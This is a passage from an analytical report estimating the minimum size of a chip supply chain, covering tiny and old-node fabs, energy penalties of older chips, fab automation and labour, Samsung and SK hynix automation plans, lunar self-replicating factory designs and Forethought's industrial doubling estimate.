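| Staff | Probably a handful | One or two dozen, plus researchers | One |
| Cost | About 500 million yen (roughly $4 million) for a basic line | Up to hundreds of millions of dollars; MIT's newest building cost $400 million | Mostly second-hand and home-built tools |
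| Feature size | About 0.5 µm by design, usually a few µm in published circuits | 0.35 µm at Berkeley | 10 µm |
| Output | At most about 500,000 tiny wafers a year | Small research batches | 15 chips in the 2021 batch |
| Bought ready-made | Machines, wafers, gases, chemicals | Machines, wafers, gases, chemicals, spare parts | Coated wafers, chemicals, vacuum parts, microscope |

The staff numbers in the table are estimates, and a Minimal Fab running day and night would need several shifts. None of the three plants makes its own inputs. Zeloof avoided one of the hardest steps by buying wafers that already had the oxide and silicon layers for the transistors' gates.

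Minimal Fab and Zeloof also avoided the need for masks and the skills to make them. Both project the pattern with a micromirror chip, the kind used in office projectors, which has hundreds of thousands of tiny movable mirrors with a memory cell under each one. Neither plant could make this chip, so each would need a stock of spares or another way to project patterns.

### How long a small plant would take to match one accelerator

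Nvidia's Blackwell processor has 208 billion transistors. The number of working transistors a plant makes in a year is

N = W × A × d × Y

where W is the number of wafers, A the usable area of each, d the number of transistors per unit of area and Y the yield.

Suppose a Minimal Fab starts one wafer a minute all year and prints one-micrometre features. Intel's processors at that size had about 700,000 transistors per square centimetre. With perfect yield, the plant would make

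525,600 × 1 × 700,000 × 1 ≈ 368 billion

transistors a year, enough for nearly two Blackwell processors by count.

A real plant would do far worse. If a chip takes 300 one-minute steps on 60 machines, each machine handles every wafer five times, so the plant finishes one wafer every five minutes. At three micrometres, the density is closer to 88,000 transistors per square centimetre. With a yield of 50 percent, the output is

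105,120 × 1 × 88,000 × 0.5 ≈ 4.6 billion

transistors a year. Matching one Blackwell processor would take 45 years. Its memory would take much longer, because 192 gigabytes of HBM has about 1.5 trillion storage cells, each with a transistor.

Larger wafers and finer features greatly reduce the number of wafers needed. A 150-millimetre wafer with 350 nm circuits holds roughly 500 million transistors, so about 400 defect-free wafers would match Blackwell's transistor count. A university laboratory that finished 100 a year would need four years, or longer at a realistic yield.

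Even then, the older chips would do much less computing. 350 nm processors ran at around 200 million cycles per second, while a modern AI processor runs at nearly two billion. If each transistor did the same work per cycle, 4,000 wafers would be needed instead of 400.

### Why older chips use more energy per calculation

A chip computes by charging and discharging its transistors and the wires between them. One such cycle uses approximately

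E = C × V²

where C is the capacitance, which measures how much charge the transistor and wire hold at a given voltage, and V is the voltage. Smaller transistors and shorter wires have less capacitance, and smaller transistors can also work at a lower voltage.

Chips at 350 nm typically ran at 3.3 volts, compared with about 0.7 volts today. The higher voltage makes the energy per cycle about 22 times as high. If the capacitance is also 20 times as high, a rough estimate based on the distance between transistors, each cycle uses about 440 times as much energy. Replacing a one-kilowatt accelerator with 350 nm chips would then take about 440 kilowatts.

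An actual computer from the 1990s would need far more. ASCI Red, an American supercomputer built from about 9,000 Intel processors at 350 nm, did 1.3 trillion calculations a second in 1997 and used about 850 kilowatts. A Blackwell accelerator does roughly 37 trillion calculations a second at the same precision. Matching that would take 28 machines like ASCI Red and about 24 megawatts. Chips designed only for AI would waste less energy than those general-purpose processors, so the right figure is between the two.

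The penalty is much smaller for chips that are only one or two generations old. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei's CloudMatrix system, with 384 of its 910C accelerators, has about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-accelerator Blackwell system but uses nearly four times the electricity, or 2.3 times as much energy per calculation. China can compensate by building more power stations, but a small group might not be able to.

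### How much worse chips would save

The fleet of a million accelerators from the first section needs 200,000 replacements a year. Making each replacement at 350 nm would take 4,000 wafers of 150 millimetres. The total would be 800 million wafers a year, with about twice the area of all the wafers the world's chip industry uses now. The fleet would also need about 440 gigawatts, not far below the average electricity consumption of the United States. These older chips might last longer than five years, but that wouldn't reduce the demand for wafers nearly enough.

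A 28 nm process is a much better compromise. It doesn't need EUV, and most of its layers need only one exposure. Nvidia's largest processor at that node had 8 billion transistors on six square centimetres, so matching Blackwell would take about ten times the silicon area, or 20 times if the chips ran at half the speed. The fleet's needs would then rise from 1,200 wafers a month to about 25,000, which is half the capacity of the large fab in the first section. By the same calculation as before, the fleet would use roughly four times as much electricity as it does now.

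Making worse chips would probably increase the number of people in the fab. In the staffing formula L = F + vQ, it reduces the minimum crew F but increases the required output Q. If a fab needs 2,000 people to make 50,000 wafers a month, a 28 nm fab making 25,000 would need 1,000, or perhaps 500 to 1,000 because its process is simpler. The earlier estimate for a minimal leading-edge fab was 300 people.

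The saving would have to come from upstream, where nobody would need to build EUV machines. For 350 nm chips, the number of plants would fall only from the earlier count of 33 to 27. The six plants for EUV modules and the one for packaging film could be dropped, as could the neon plant, because the new Russian machine uses a solid-state laser. Factories for ordinary lenses and light sources would have to be added. The supply chain would still need all nine families of tools, and even an old process can involve many separate machines, as the 84 types of equipment for East Germany's chip show.

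The number of parts suppliers should fall more sharply. A 350 nm lithography machine is much simpler than one with 100,000 parts, and ZNTC could develop one in a few years. Nobody has published a full supplier list for such a machine, so it is hard to say whether the earlier estimate of several hundred to a few thousand facilities would fall by half or by 90 percent.

Old chips look much more practical if the goal is far smaller than a million accelerators. Barnett notes that a frontier AI model may take 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train but can run on a cluster of a few. If eight accelerators are enough, matching their processors at 350 nm would take about 32,000 wafers if every chip worked, or 64,000 if half did. An old fab producing 10,000 wafers a month could make the 64,000 in about six and a half months, and the chips would use about 3.5 megawatts.

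This is optimistic, because several million small chips would have to work as one computer. Moving data between them could take more time and energy than the calculations themselves. The memory would also require additional wafers. A few hundred people could perhaps run such a fab, but they would still need most of the 27 kinds of plant once their stocks and spare parts ran out.

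## Which fab jobs machines already do and which still need people

In a modern fab, machines carry the wafers, choose the next tool for each one and check the results. Most technicians maintain and repair the tools, and many engineers develop new processes or work out why chips fail. Samsung and SK hynix want their fabs to be much more autonomous by 2030, but as of late 2026 robots have barely begun to do maintenance.

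### How a wafer gets through an automated fab

Wafers travel in sealed carriers that hold 25 each. Small vehicles on ceiling rails pick up a carrier and lower it onto the loading port of the next tool, where a robot arm takes the wafers out one by one. Weight was one reason Intel decided to automate all transport within the bays of its 300 mm fabs. A full carrier of 300 mm wafers weighs about 7 kilograms, twice as much as one of 200 mm wafers, and Jefferson and Willbrandt (1999), of Intel, wanted to stop people carrying and loading them by hand because of the risk of injury.

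A program called the manufacturing execution system stores the list of steps for every lot, a group of wafers that travel together. *Semiconductor Fabs III*, an essay by someone who works in a less advanced fab, follows one lot through its first steps. Before sending the lot to a furnace, the software checks that the furnace is free, approved for the step and correctly set. It also checks recent test wafers for film thickness, stray particles and metal contamination. Then it selects the recipe, which sets things like temperature, time and gas flow. A person choosing from a menu could easily confuse two recipes whose codes differ by one character.

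Software can also adjust the recipe from lot to lot. If one step leaves a film slightly too thick, the software can run the next step a little longer. Engineers call this feed-forward control. For a sensitive step, the fab may process three wafers first, measure them and correct the settings for the other 22 in the lot.

Sensors record each tool's activity, and fault-detection software checks the data for anything unusual. The essay's example fab has 1,000 tools with 250 signals each. At one reading a second, they produce 125 gigabytes an hour, or about a petabyte (a million gigabytes) a year. If a measurement looks wrong, a well-automated fab measures the lot again automatically, which delays the lot by about two hours, compared with about four if a person has to do it.

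### How much labour this saves

Chipmakers rarely publish how many wafer moves still need a person or how often someone has to open each tool, but a rough calculation shows how much work the transport system does. A fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month fills 2,000 carriers. If each carrier stops at 1,000 tools (a guess, since one tool can do several of the 2,000 steps), the fab makes two million moves a month, or about three every four seconds. At five minutes per move, carrying the wafers by hand would take about 1,000 full-time workers, slightly more than the total number of technicians estimated earlier for a large fab.

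The earlier estimate also puts an upper limit on the maintenance that people still do. With 190 technicians on duty at all times for 2,000 tools, each tool gets an average of at most 16 hours of a technician's time a week.

A fab can automate most of its processes and still need many workers. Infineon, a German chipmaker, automated 92 percent of the processes in its 20-year-old Dresden plant, where over 200 robots worked alongside about 2,000 staff, according to the City of Dresden's *Semiconductor technology 4.0* (2022). The 92 percent is a share of processes, not of working hours, so the remaining 8 percent may take much more than 8 percent of the labour. Infineon's newest fab in the city, which opened in 2026, is creating 1,000 jobs, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Infineon opens Dresden fab*.

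Another fab in Dresden, owned by Bosch, is better evidence of how few people can run a modern plant. It makes car chips on 300-millimetre wafers, with features down to 65 nm, and completed its first fully automated production run in January 2021. In July 2022, a year after full-scale production began, it had about 380 employees, or about 76 on site at a time if they all worked shifts. The total is not far above the minimum crew of 300 estimated earlier for a leading-edge fab, but Bosch's process is much simpler and the company has other chip experts elsewhere. Bosch expected to employ up to 700 people at the plant once it was complete.

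Samsung has published a before-and-after comparison for packaging, which used to need far more manual work than wafer processing. Its unmanned packaging lines cut manufacturing staff by 85 percent and equipment failures by 90 percent, according to Tsai and Lin in *Samsung automating semiconductor packaging, doubling efficiency*. These lines made up only about a fifth of Samsung's packaging lines in 2023. Some of the operators moved to a control centre outside the line, so the company may have saved less than 85 percent of the labour.

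Earlier attempts to automate packaging failed because companies couldn't get the necessary data out of their machines. SEMI describes automated vehicles that needed one or two operators to walk beside them and direct them.

### The work that is left

| Work | What people still do | Automation so far |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive maintenance | Open tools, clean chambers, replace worn parts | A few robot arms on trial |
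| Repairs | Find the fault, fix it, prove that the tool works again | Software suggests causes and runs some checks |
| Parts and chemicals | Bring parts to tools, change drums and gas cylinders | Pipes deliver most bulk supplies; mobile robots carry some goods |
| Failure analysis | Cut open faulty chips and decide what went wrong | Software finds and sorts defects |
| New processes | Design experiments, approve changes | Software splits lots and compares results |

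Repairs are hard to automate because the technician often doesn't know at the start what needs doing. In an example from *Semiconductor Fabs III*, a technician removes several parts from a faulty wafer lift and finds that one is sticking at the end of its range. The technician replaces it and two similar parts, since the machine is already open, and puts the others back. A robot could be programmed to replace those three parts, but only after someone had worked out which parts to replace.

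Software can still make this work faster, although people have to do the repairs. McKinsey's *Revolutionizing semiconductor fab operations with AI* estimates that automatic checks after a breakdown can cut downtime by 30 percent, or about 15 hours per failure, which implies that a typical failure stops a tool for 50 hours. It also estimates that language models can free up to 20 percent of maintenance technicians' time by finding the right page of a manual or records of similar faults. For 950 technicians, that would equal the work of up to 190 people. These are a consultancy's estimates of what is possible.

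### Robots in the cleanroom

The toolmaker Lam Research has put a maintenance cobot, a robot arm that can safely work next to people, into a leading customer's production fab. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Increasing Roles For Robotics In Fabs*, Lam's chief executive said the cobot made tools perform more alike and kept them available for longer, but gave no figures. Cobots like this still rely on human direction, so they don't replace the technician.

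Inspection is easier to automate because the robot doesn't have to take anything apart. The Taiwanese chipmaker UMC has tested mobile robots on inspection rounds at one fab and plans to use them at others. GlobalFoundries uses robots to watch equipment that staff rarely had time to check. Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, Spot, can read gauges and detect air leaks. Wheeled robots can also carry wafers between tools in old fabs whose ceilings are too low for overhead rails.

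The main obstacle to robots doing more of the maintenance is the limited dexterity of their hands. In the same article, an engineer at Samsung's Austin plant says that fitting an O-ring (a rubber seal) or driving a screw is still hard for a robot. A human hand can move in 23 independent ways, more than most robot hands can. The engineer expects humanoid robots to work alongside people for some time and gradually take over harder tasks.

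Samsung is building a humanoid robot for precise factory work and plans to show it in January 2027. Each finger joint has its own motor, so the robot can turn an object or adjust its grip (Kim, 2026, *Samsung to unveil precision manufacturing humanoid robot at CES 2027*). The company's directors watched a demonstration in November 2026, but Samsung hasn't published any test of the robot in a fab.

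### What Samsung and SK hynix plan for 2030

Samsung (2026) announced that it would turn all its manufacturing, including phones and appliances as well as chips, into "AI-Driven Factories" by 2030, with software agents for production, quality and logistics and several kinds of robot. Press reports such as Tom's Hardware's *Samsung plans to eliminate humans from its chip fabs by 2030* describe a goal of factories without people, which the announcement doesn't promise. According to the Tom's Hardware article, the sensing system Samsung was developing could so far automatically handle only the evenness of the plasma in its tools.

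The schedule for robots makes a fully unmanned fab by 2030 look unlikely. Samsung's chip division has a new robotics team, which plans to choose partner companies by the end of 2026, evaluate their technology in 2027 and put robots into fabs from 2028, according to 이 (2026), in *삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다*, a report in a South Korean technology newspaper. That leaves about two years to replace everyone who maintains equipment, supplies parts and looks after the building. Robots will probably start with preventive maintenance, according to Wang (2026), in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*.

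Samsung has made more progress with sharing data. About 60 partners, mostly equipment suppliers, have joined a platform that gives them live data from its fabs, so they can diagnose some faults without sending a technician. *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage* (Saleem, 2026) connects the plan with that year's labour dispute. The dispute may have made automation more attractive, but Samsung already had the 2030 goal for its packaging plants in 2023.

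SK hynix also plans an "autonomous fab" by 2030. AI trained on its engineers' judgements has already cut the time needed for work such as equipment maintenance and defect analysis by more than half, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix to Build 'Autonomous Fab' by 2030* (2026). The company hasn't said how many fewer workers it needs as a result. It expects robots to reduce its stock of parts by about 30 percent.

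Both companies are building digital twins, computer models of a fab that engineers can use to test changes before making them in the real one. These models can help plan production but can't do physical repairs such as replacing a pump. SK hynix's twin passed a proof of concept in 2025 and will enter commercial use in phases, according to IEEE ComSoc's *SK Telecom applies digital twins to SK Hynix semiconductor fabs*. NVIDIA, which supplies the software for both companies, called Samsung's twin a significant step towards a fully autonomous fab.

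Mobile robots are new enough in fabs that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron are reportedly still working out a common standard for charging them (Chen, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*).

Mark da Silva, who leads SEMI's work on smart manufacturing, doesn't think "lights-out" fabs with no people are realistic. He says in Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Takes Aim At Chip Industry Workforce Training* that fabs will always need some humans, and that plants with older equipment will be slower to automate. Slower automation there matters for a complete supply chain because the control chips inside new tools mostly come from older fabs. But "always" is a strong claim. His reason is that people will have to build and program the robots, which is more about total employment than about who has to be in the fab.

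### Would robots produce more chips?

An engineer who develops AI models for a Samsung fab in the United States has argued that advanced fabs are already fully automated except for maintenance and repair, so even capable humanoid robots would increase production only slightly. The engineer estimated that if AI could suddenly do all office work at ten times human speed, and good humanoids were also available, world capacity for advanced chips would grow by 16.8 to 18.2 percent a year over the next two or three years, instead of 14 percent.

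The difference is small at first. After three years, capacity would be

1.14³ ≈ 1.48

times its present level on the normal trend, and

1.182³ ≈ 1.65

times on the engineer's highest estimate. The world would have about 11 percent more capacity than otherwise, or 8 percent more at the lower growth rate.

The engineer gives several reasons why growth wouldn't speed up more. ASML and its suppliers can't quickly make many more EUV machines. Engineers have to run real wafers to find out why chips fail, and each run takes months. Concrete needs time to harden, and new equipment needs weeks of testing. Fabs would also have to confirm that robots are reliable before depending on them, because a robot that confused two similar seals could cause huge losses. And technicians aren't very hard to replace, since entry-level training can take as little as eight to ten weeks.

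The engineer admits that the growth figures are a guess based on experience, but the reasoning is plausible for the next few years. It is weaker over a longer period, when robots could also build more fabs and toolmaking plants. The estimate also assumes that human technicians remain available.

The minimum crew a fab needs depends on every task that only a person can do, however rarely it comes up. If robots took over all the maintenance in a fully staffed fab, it could do without 950 technicians but might produce hardly any more wafers, because growth is limited by whatever is scarcest at the moment, which may be EUV machines.

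SK hynix wants to automate in order to grow. Its head of digital transformation, quoted in The Korea Times (2026), said that new fabs take a long time to build, so the company also has to get more out of existing ones. A company with this aim might automate the jobs that slow down production and leave many others to people.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects something similar across the economy. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, he argues that it will usually be cheaper to let specialised machines do 95 to 99 percent of a job and hire a person for the rest. If machines did 95 percent of the technicians' work in a fab and staffing fell in proportion, 48 technicians would remain out of 950. With five people to a post, about ten would be on duty at a time. If the fab still had the 60 specialities assumed earlier, each person on duty would have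 to cover six. That might be possible if software told them what to do, but without such help the fab would need more people than the remaining hours of work alone would require.

### Could machines learn what the workers know?

Lee gives another reason to doubt that machines could soon take over, which is that thousands of workers have tacit knowledge, such as which settings keep a particular machine from causing a particular problem. If everyone in the chip industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, Lee thinks the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the fabs.

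Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge while the workers are still there, because automating their jobs is profitable. Cotra also argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and learn by trial and error.

The first reply changes Lee's scenario by giving the experts time to pass on what they know. Technicians already write down what they replaced and why, and the software company Tignis sells a system that records senior engineers' rules for spotting problems, with comments that their successors can read. But a repair note rarely describes how hard to press a seal into place, so an AI would have to learn that from robots or from sensors that technicians wear.

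There is good evidence that a fab's productivity depends on more than its machines. *Benchmarking semiconductor manufacturing* (Leachman and Hodges, 1996) compared 16 fabs in the United States, Asia and Europe. The fabs had very similar equipment and processes, but important measures of their productivity differed by factors of three to five. Intel addressed this problem with a policy called Copy Exactly, under which a new fab reproduces everything it can from an existing one, even details that nobody has shown to matter.

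TSMC's expansion into Arizona is a more recent test. The company started building there in 2021 and planned to begin production in 2024. In July 2023 it postponed production to 2025 because it couldn't find enough skilled workers to install the equipment. It flew in experienced technicians from Taiwan, where it had also trained about 600 of its American engineers. In August 2024 the New York Times reported that about half of the site's 2,200 employees had come from Taiwan. Two months later, Bloomberg reported that the yield in trial production was about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. Volume production began by the end of 2024.

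TSMC's experience in Arizona supports Lee on one point, because the company had all its own manuals, recipes and data and still needed to send people there. It also supports Cotra's first reply, because newcomers learned the work from experienced staff in a year or two. An AI that could watch the same staff might learn it too, if it had a body that could do the work. That experience doesn't show what would happen if every expert were gone. Fujian Jinhua came closer to that situation when it lost its American engineers before it had learned to run its tools, and it soon stopped work.

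Cotra's second reply depends on how many attempts the AI would need. TSMC takes one to two years to bring a new fab to full output. If wafers take four months to pass through the fab, that is time for three to six passes, one after another. If an AI without expert help needed three times as many passes, it would take three to six years. If it needed ten times as many, it would take 10 to 20 years, which is close to Lee's estimate. It could save time by running many experiments at once and testing short sequences of steps separately, but mistakes would damage tools that it might not be able to replace.

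An operator supplying only a fleet of a million accelerators wouldn't have to match TSMC's productivity. The fleet needs only a fortieth of a large fab's output, and even the least productive fabs that Leachman and Hodges studied were still making chips. The operator could accept a fab five times less productive than the best, as long as the tools kept working.

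## Design studies of factories that copy themselves

A factory that could build a complete copy of itself from raw materials would need no outside suppliers, so a working design would show how small a self-sufficient industry can be. Engineers have studied such factories in some detail since 1980, mostly for use on the Moon. In the best-known designs, the factory would make most of its own mass from lunar soil, but none of these designs includes a detailed method for making modern chips.

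The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of a self-copying machine in the 1940s and 1950s. His machine has an arm, a memory tape and a supply of loose parts. It follows the tape to pick out the right parts and join them into a second machine, then copies the tape into that machine and switches it on. Because the machine copies the tape in a separate step, the plan on the tape doesn't have to contain a plan of itself. Von Neumann also proved that self-copying is possible in an abstract version, a grid of cells with 29 possible states each. His machine starts with ready-made parts, which a real factory would have to make.

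### NASA's lunar factory

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) reports the results of a 1980 NASA summer study on this problem. The design starts with a 100-tonne "seed", roughly the mass that four Apollo missions could have landed on the Moon. Robots take a year to unpack it into a disc 120 metres across. The seed then makes 100 tonnes of its own components a year, enough for one copy.

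| Subsystem | Estimated mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Solar panels | 22 |
| Chemical processing | 15.3 to 76.4 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 4 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Parts fabrication | 0.1 to 20.4 |
| Assembly robots, warehouse and transport | 2.1 to 3.2 |
| Navigation beacons | 1 |
| Total | 63 to 146 |

The plan for parts fabrication covers casting and laser cutting but leaves electronics to a separate paper. The original table lists 3 tonnes for electronics fabrication, in brackets, and the table's lower total can't include it. Three tonnes is very little for a chip plant. East Germany needed 84 types of equipment to make its one-megabit chip, and dividing 3 tonnes among them would allow an average of about 36 kilograms per type. A single EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes, which is more than the whole seed.

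The team designed the factory to run without people, but it also considered having workers on Earth operate it by remote control or supervise a computer that did the routine work. People could also live in the factory and help it copy itself.

A full description of the seed would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes. Storing it would have taken about four million of the 64-kilobit memory chips that were new in 1980. Today, one or two stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) can hold it.

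If every seed copied itself once a year, there would be 512 seeds after ten working years, with the first spent unpacking. If all the seeds worked together on each new copy, there would be about 12,000 seeds, and together they would make over a million tonnes of equipment a year. These figures assume that nothing wears out and no part is missing.

### Closure in matter, energy and information

Freitas and Gilbreath divide closure into three parts. Matter closure means the factory can make all its own parts and materials, energy closure means it can power the work, and information closure means it can control the work. Closure also depends on quantity and speed, because a factory that can make every kind of part may still make too few or make them too slowly.

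To reach full matter closure, a designer lists every part in the factory and adds a machine for each one the factory can't make. The new machines have parts of their own, which may require more machines. If each kind of part adds r new kinds on average, a list of 1,000 kinds grows to

1,000 / (1 − r)

as long as r is less than 1. The total is 2,000 kinds at r = 0.5 and 100,000 at r = 0.99. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends. Freitas and Gilbreath point out that the world's industry already makes all its own machines, so a finite list must exist. They couldn't say how small it could be, and concluded that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy "remains unknown".

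They did calculate how much lunar soil the factory would have to process to get the right chemical elements. For each element, the soil needed per kilogram of finished machine is

R = O / (E × I)

where O is the element's share of the machine, I its share of the soil and E the share that the factory manages to extract. If a machine is 1 percent copper, the soil contains 14.4 parts per million and extraction is 93 percent efficient, R is about 750. A 100-tonne copy would then take 75,000 tonnes of soil.

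The amount of soil needed depends heavily on how many elements the design uses. A factory that uses 18 elements needs 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine, while one that uses the 84 elements of American industry needs nearly 3,000. In both cases, 2 to 14 kilograms is enough for more than 90 percent closure. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who presented the same design, therefore suggest that it may be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95 percent and import the rest. These imports, which engineers call "vitamin parts", might include chips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

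However, a factory can have the right elements for a part without being able to make it. Silicon makes up 20 percent of the soil in the lunar plains, so the factory would have plenty of silicon even if it couldn't make chips.

### How much a nearly complete factory imports

A system of mass M with closure c imports

(1 − c) × M

for each copy. At 96 percent closure, a 100-tonne factory needs 4 tonnes from outside, and at 90 percent it needs 10.

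The electronics alone could account for those 4 tonnes. A later plan by NASA engineers lists the electronics in each machine separately (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016, *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*). The electronics weigh about 390 kilograms in a 7.7-tonne set of machines, or 5 percent. A factory that made everything except its electronics would therefore have about 95 percent closure.

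Metzger and colleagues at NASA's Kennedy Space Center propose starting with a set of machines that can't copy itself. Operators on Earth would use it to make cruder machines, 2.5 times as heavy as the originals because the first lunar metals would be poor. Each later generation would improve on the one before. The last column of this table assumes that electronics remain 5 percent of the mass.

| Generation | Progress in electronics | Electronics made on the Moon | Imports per 100 tonnes of new equipment |
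|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete machines arrive from Earth | None | 100 tonnes |
| 2 | Electronics arrive in finished boxes; simple parts such as resistors follow | Very little | About 5 tonnes |
| 3 | Local circuit boards with imported chips | 90% | 500 kg |
| 4 | Lithography machines built, using imported chips | 95% | 250 kg |
| 5 | Local chips, less dense than those from Earth | 99% | 50 kg |
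| 6 | Everything made locally | 100% | None |

By the third generation, the system makes 99.5 percent of its own parts by mass, but it still imports all its chips, which are the hardest parts to make.

The plan takes a little over a decade with two years per generation, though slower versions take about 20 years. It requires 41 tonnes from Earth if the 3D printers that make the parts run at full speed, and 12 tonnes if they run at half speed. The fast version ends with up to 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 humanoid robots, and the slow one with 156 tonnes and 60 robots.

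Chip imports would become too expensive because they grow with the industry. Metzger and colleagues estimate that the launch to low Earth orbit alone costs about $40,000 for each kilogram landed on the Moon. At that rate, launching half a percent of 40,000 tonnes, or 200 tonnes, would cost $8 billion. Each later doubling of the industry would cost as much as all the growth before it.

Shipping chips is cheap on Earth, but a growing system would still use up a stockpile quickly. Suppose one system starts with enough chips for 100 copies, and the number of systems doubles every year. After six years there are 63 copies, and the chips run out during the seventh. If a single system only replaced all its own chips once a decade, the same stock would last 1,000 years, provided the chips survived storage. A growing system would therefore need a chip plant much sooner than one that only replaces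 its chips.

### Could the lunar plan work?

The assumed printing speed is doubtful. Metzger and colleagues assume that each of eight printers makes half a kilogram of parts an hour, but commercial machines of the time made 0.10 to 0.15. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) repeats the calculation at 0.1 kilograms an hour. Output from the first set falls from 24.5 to 4.9 tonnes a year, and the energy used per kilogram rises fivefold. Metzger and colleagues suggest casting many of the parts instead, which is faster.

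Their model also includes 80 tonnes of construction equipment and 10 tonnes of metal for dust-free laboratories, but no design for a lithography machine. They expect that in a few decades robots will build these machines on the Moon as easily as people do on Earth. The machines are hard to build even on Earth, where ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers. An older type, like Russia's 350 nm machine, would be enough for the crude chips they have in mind, but Russia could buy parts from an existing industry.

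AI has advanced faster than the plan assumed. Its forecast had robots reaching the intelligence of a mouse by 2030, the most the lunar industry was expected to need before it became self-supporting. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, judges in his newsletter *Import AI 480* that AI is already past that level. He estimates that landing the 12 to 41 tonnes with SpaceX's Starship rocket would cost $1.5 billion to $4.2 billion. Information closure and transport therefore look less difficult than matter closure.

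### How a small missing mass can hide a large industry

The fleet of a million accelerators from the first section needs about 15,000 processor wafers a year, which weigh 2 tonnes in total at 130 grams each. Replacing everything that wears out in the supply chain for these wafers would probably take several hundred to a few thousand facilities.

Adding a fab to the 100-tonne factory would make copying very slow. Suppose the fab has 2,000 tools that weigh, at a guess, five tonnes each on average. The factory would then weigh 10,100 tonnes but still make only 100 tonnes of equipment a year, so a copy would take 101 years. If the fab served 1,000 of these 100-tonne factories, together they would weigh 110,000 tonnes, make 100,000 tonnes of equipment a year and copy themselves in 1.1 years.

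A self-copying system with modern chips would therefore probably have to be far larger than NASA's seed. A plant like Japan's Minimal Fab would add much less mass, but it would make far fewer transistors. Metzger and colleagues also prefer a network of specialised sites, with one laboratory making chips for all the others. This arrangement resembles industry on Earth and saves equipment, but it makes every other site depend on that laboratory.

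### Replacing chips with vacuum tubes

Another way to reach full closure is to give up modern chips. In *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (2016), the engineer Ellery argued that a chip foundry, which costs around 10 billion and uses some 30 complex processes, is "totally infeasible" as part of a self-copying machine. Ellery would use vacuum tubes, which control a current between metal electrodes in an evacuated glass or ceramic shell. They need only a few materials, such as tungsten, nickel and glass. *Is In Situ Electronics Fabrication Feasible on the Moon?* (2022) also concludes that tubes can be made on the Moon but transistors can't.

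Ellery's 2022 paper, *Bootstrapping Neural Electronics from Lunar Resources for In-Situ Artificial Intelligence Applications*, lists several obstacles to making chips on the Moon. Some apply only there, such as the shortage of common chemicals and the harsh temperatures and radiation. Others are the cost of foundries and the strict control of conditions inside them. A factory on Earth would have air, water and carbon, but it would still have to build and maintain the fab.

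Tubes can last a long time. Ellery cites one in a BBC transmitter that ran for 232,592 hours, or more than 26 years. But they are large and use a lot of power. ENIAC, a computer from the 1940s, had almost 17,500 tubes, weighed over 25 tonnes and used 150 kilowatts. Ellery accepts that a conventional computer made from tubes would be far too big, and proposes analogue neural networks instead. These compute directly with voltages and currents, so they need fewer components for tasks such as steering a rover.

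Vacuum-tube circuits could control simple machines, but they couldn't run today's AI models. At ENIAC's mass and power per tube, replacing the 208 billion transistors in Nvidia's Blackwell processor would take about 300 million tonnes of equipment and 1.8 terawatts, around half the world's electricity. If every tube lasted as long as the BBC's, about 250 would fail each second. Ellery thinks tubes could be made much smaller, but even if they used a thousandth of the power, one processor would need 1.8 gigawatts.

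Analogue networks wouldn't save enough components to change this. In one of Ellery's circuits, each adjustable connection uses two tubes. An AI model with 100 billion such connections would need 200 billion tubes, which is about the number of transistors in Blackwell. Fixed connections could use resistors, but then the network couldn't learn.

Ellery's design is therefore evidence that a factory might copy itself without modern chips, as long as its control system is simple. A factory that had to be run by large AI models would need a fab or imported chips.

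### Forethought's estimate of doubling in a year

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note from a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, asks how fast automated industry could grow on Earth. It describes three stages:

- AI first directs human workers, for example by watching through cameras and giving advice. Better workers, better-run firms and more people in manual jobs might together raise physical output about tenfold.
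- Robots then replace the workers. Factories full of different machines can collectively make more factories and robots.
- Finally, very small machines build things at the scale of atoms. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Forethought suggests that such machines might double in days or weeks.

The estimate of about a year is for the beginning of the second stage, with today's physical technology but plenty of AI to control it. It compares the capital in American manufacturing with the value that manufacturing adds each year:

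$5.4 trillion / $2.6 trillion ≈ 2.1 years

Forethought's text, citing the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, has "billions" where the correct unit must be trillions. A single 2 nm fab costs about $28 billion, five times the printed figure for all American manufacturing. Manufacturing was also about a tenth of the $26 trillion American economy in 2022, which fits a value of $2.6 trillion. The mistake doesn't affect the ratio.

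Forethought then adjusts the two years upward, because complex factories often take more than a year to build and because the ratio ignores human labour, which makes up very roughly half the cost of new capital. It also adjusts downward, because automated factories can run day and night and better management by AI might shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. The resulting doubling time is about one year or less.

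A second method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would do work worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. If new factories had to be built quickly, the payback time would rise to one or two years, though free AI labour for planning and design might halve it. Forethought puts less weight on this method. One passage also gives "a few years" as the likely initial doubling time, so the one-year figure is better treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

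There are other reasons to expect slower growth. Much of American manufacturing produces food, fuel and medicine, and those plants can't easily switch to making machine tools. Manufacturers also buy ore, electricity and transport from other industries, which would have to grow too. These problems matter less if an economy has decades to adjust.

### Does the average apply to fabs and lithography tools?

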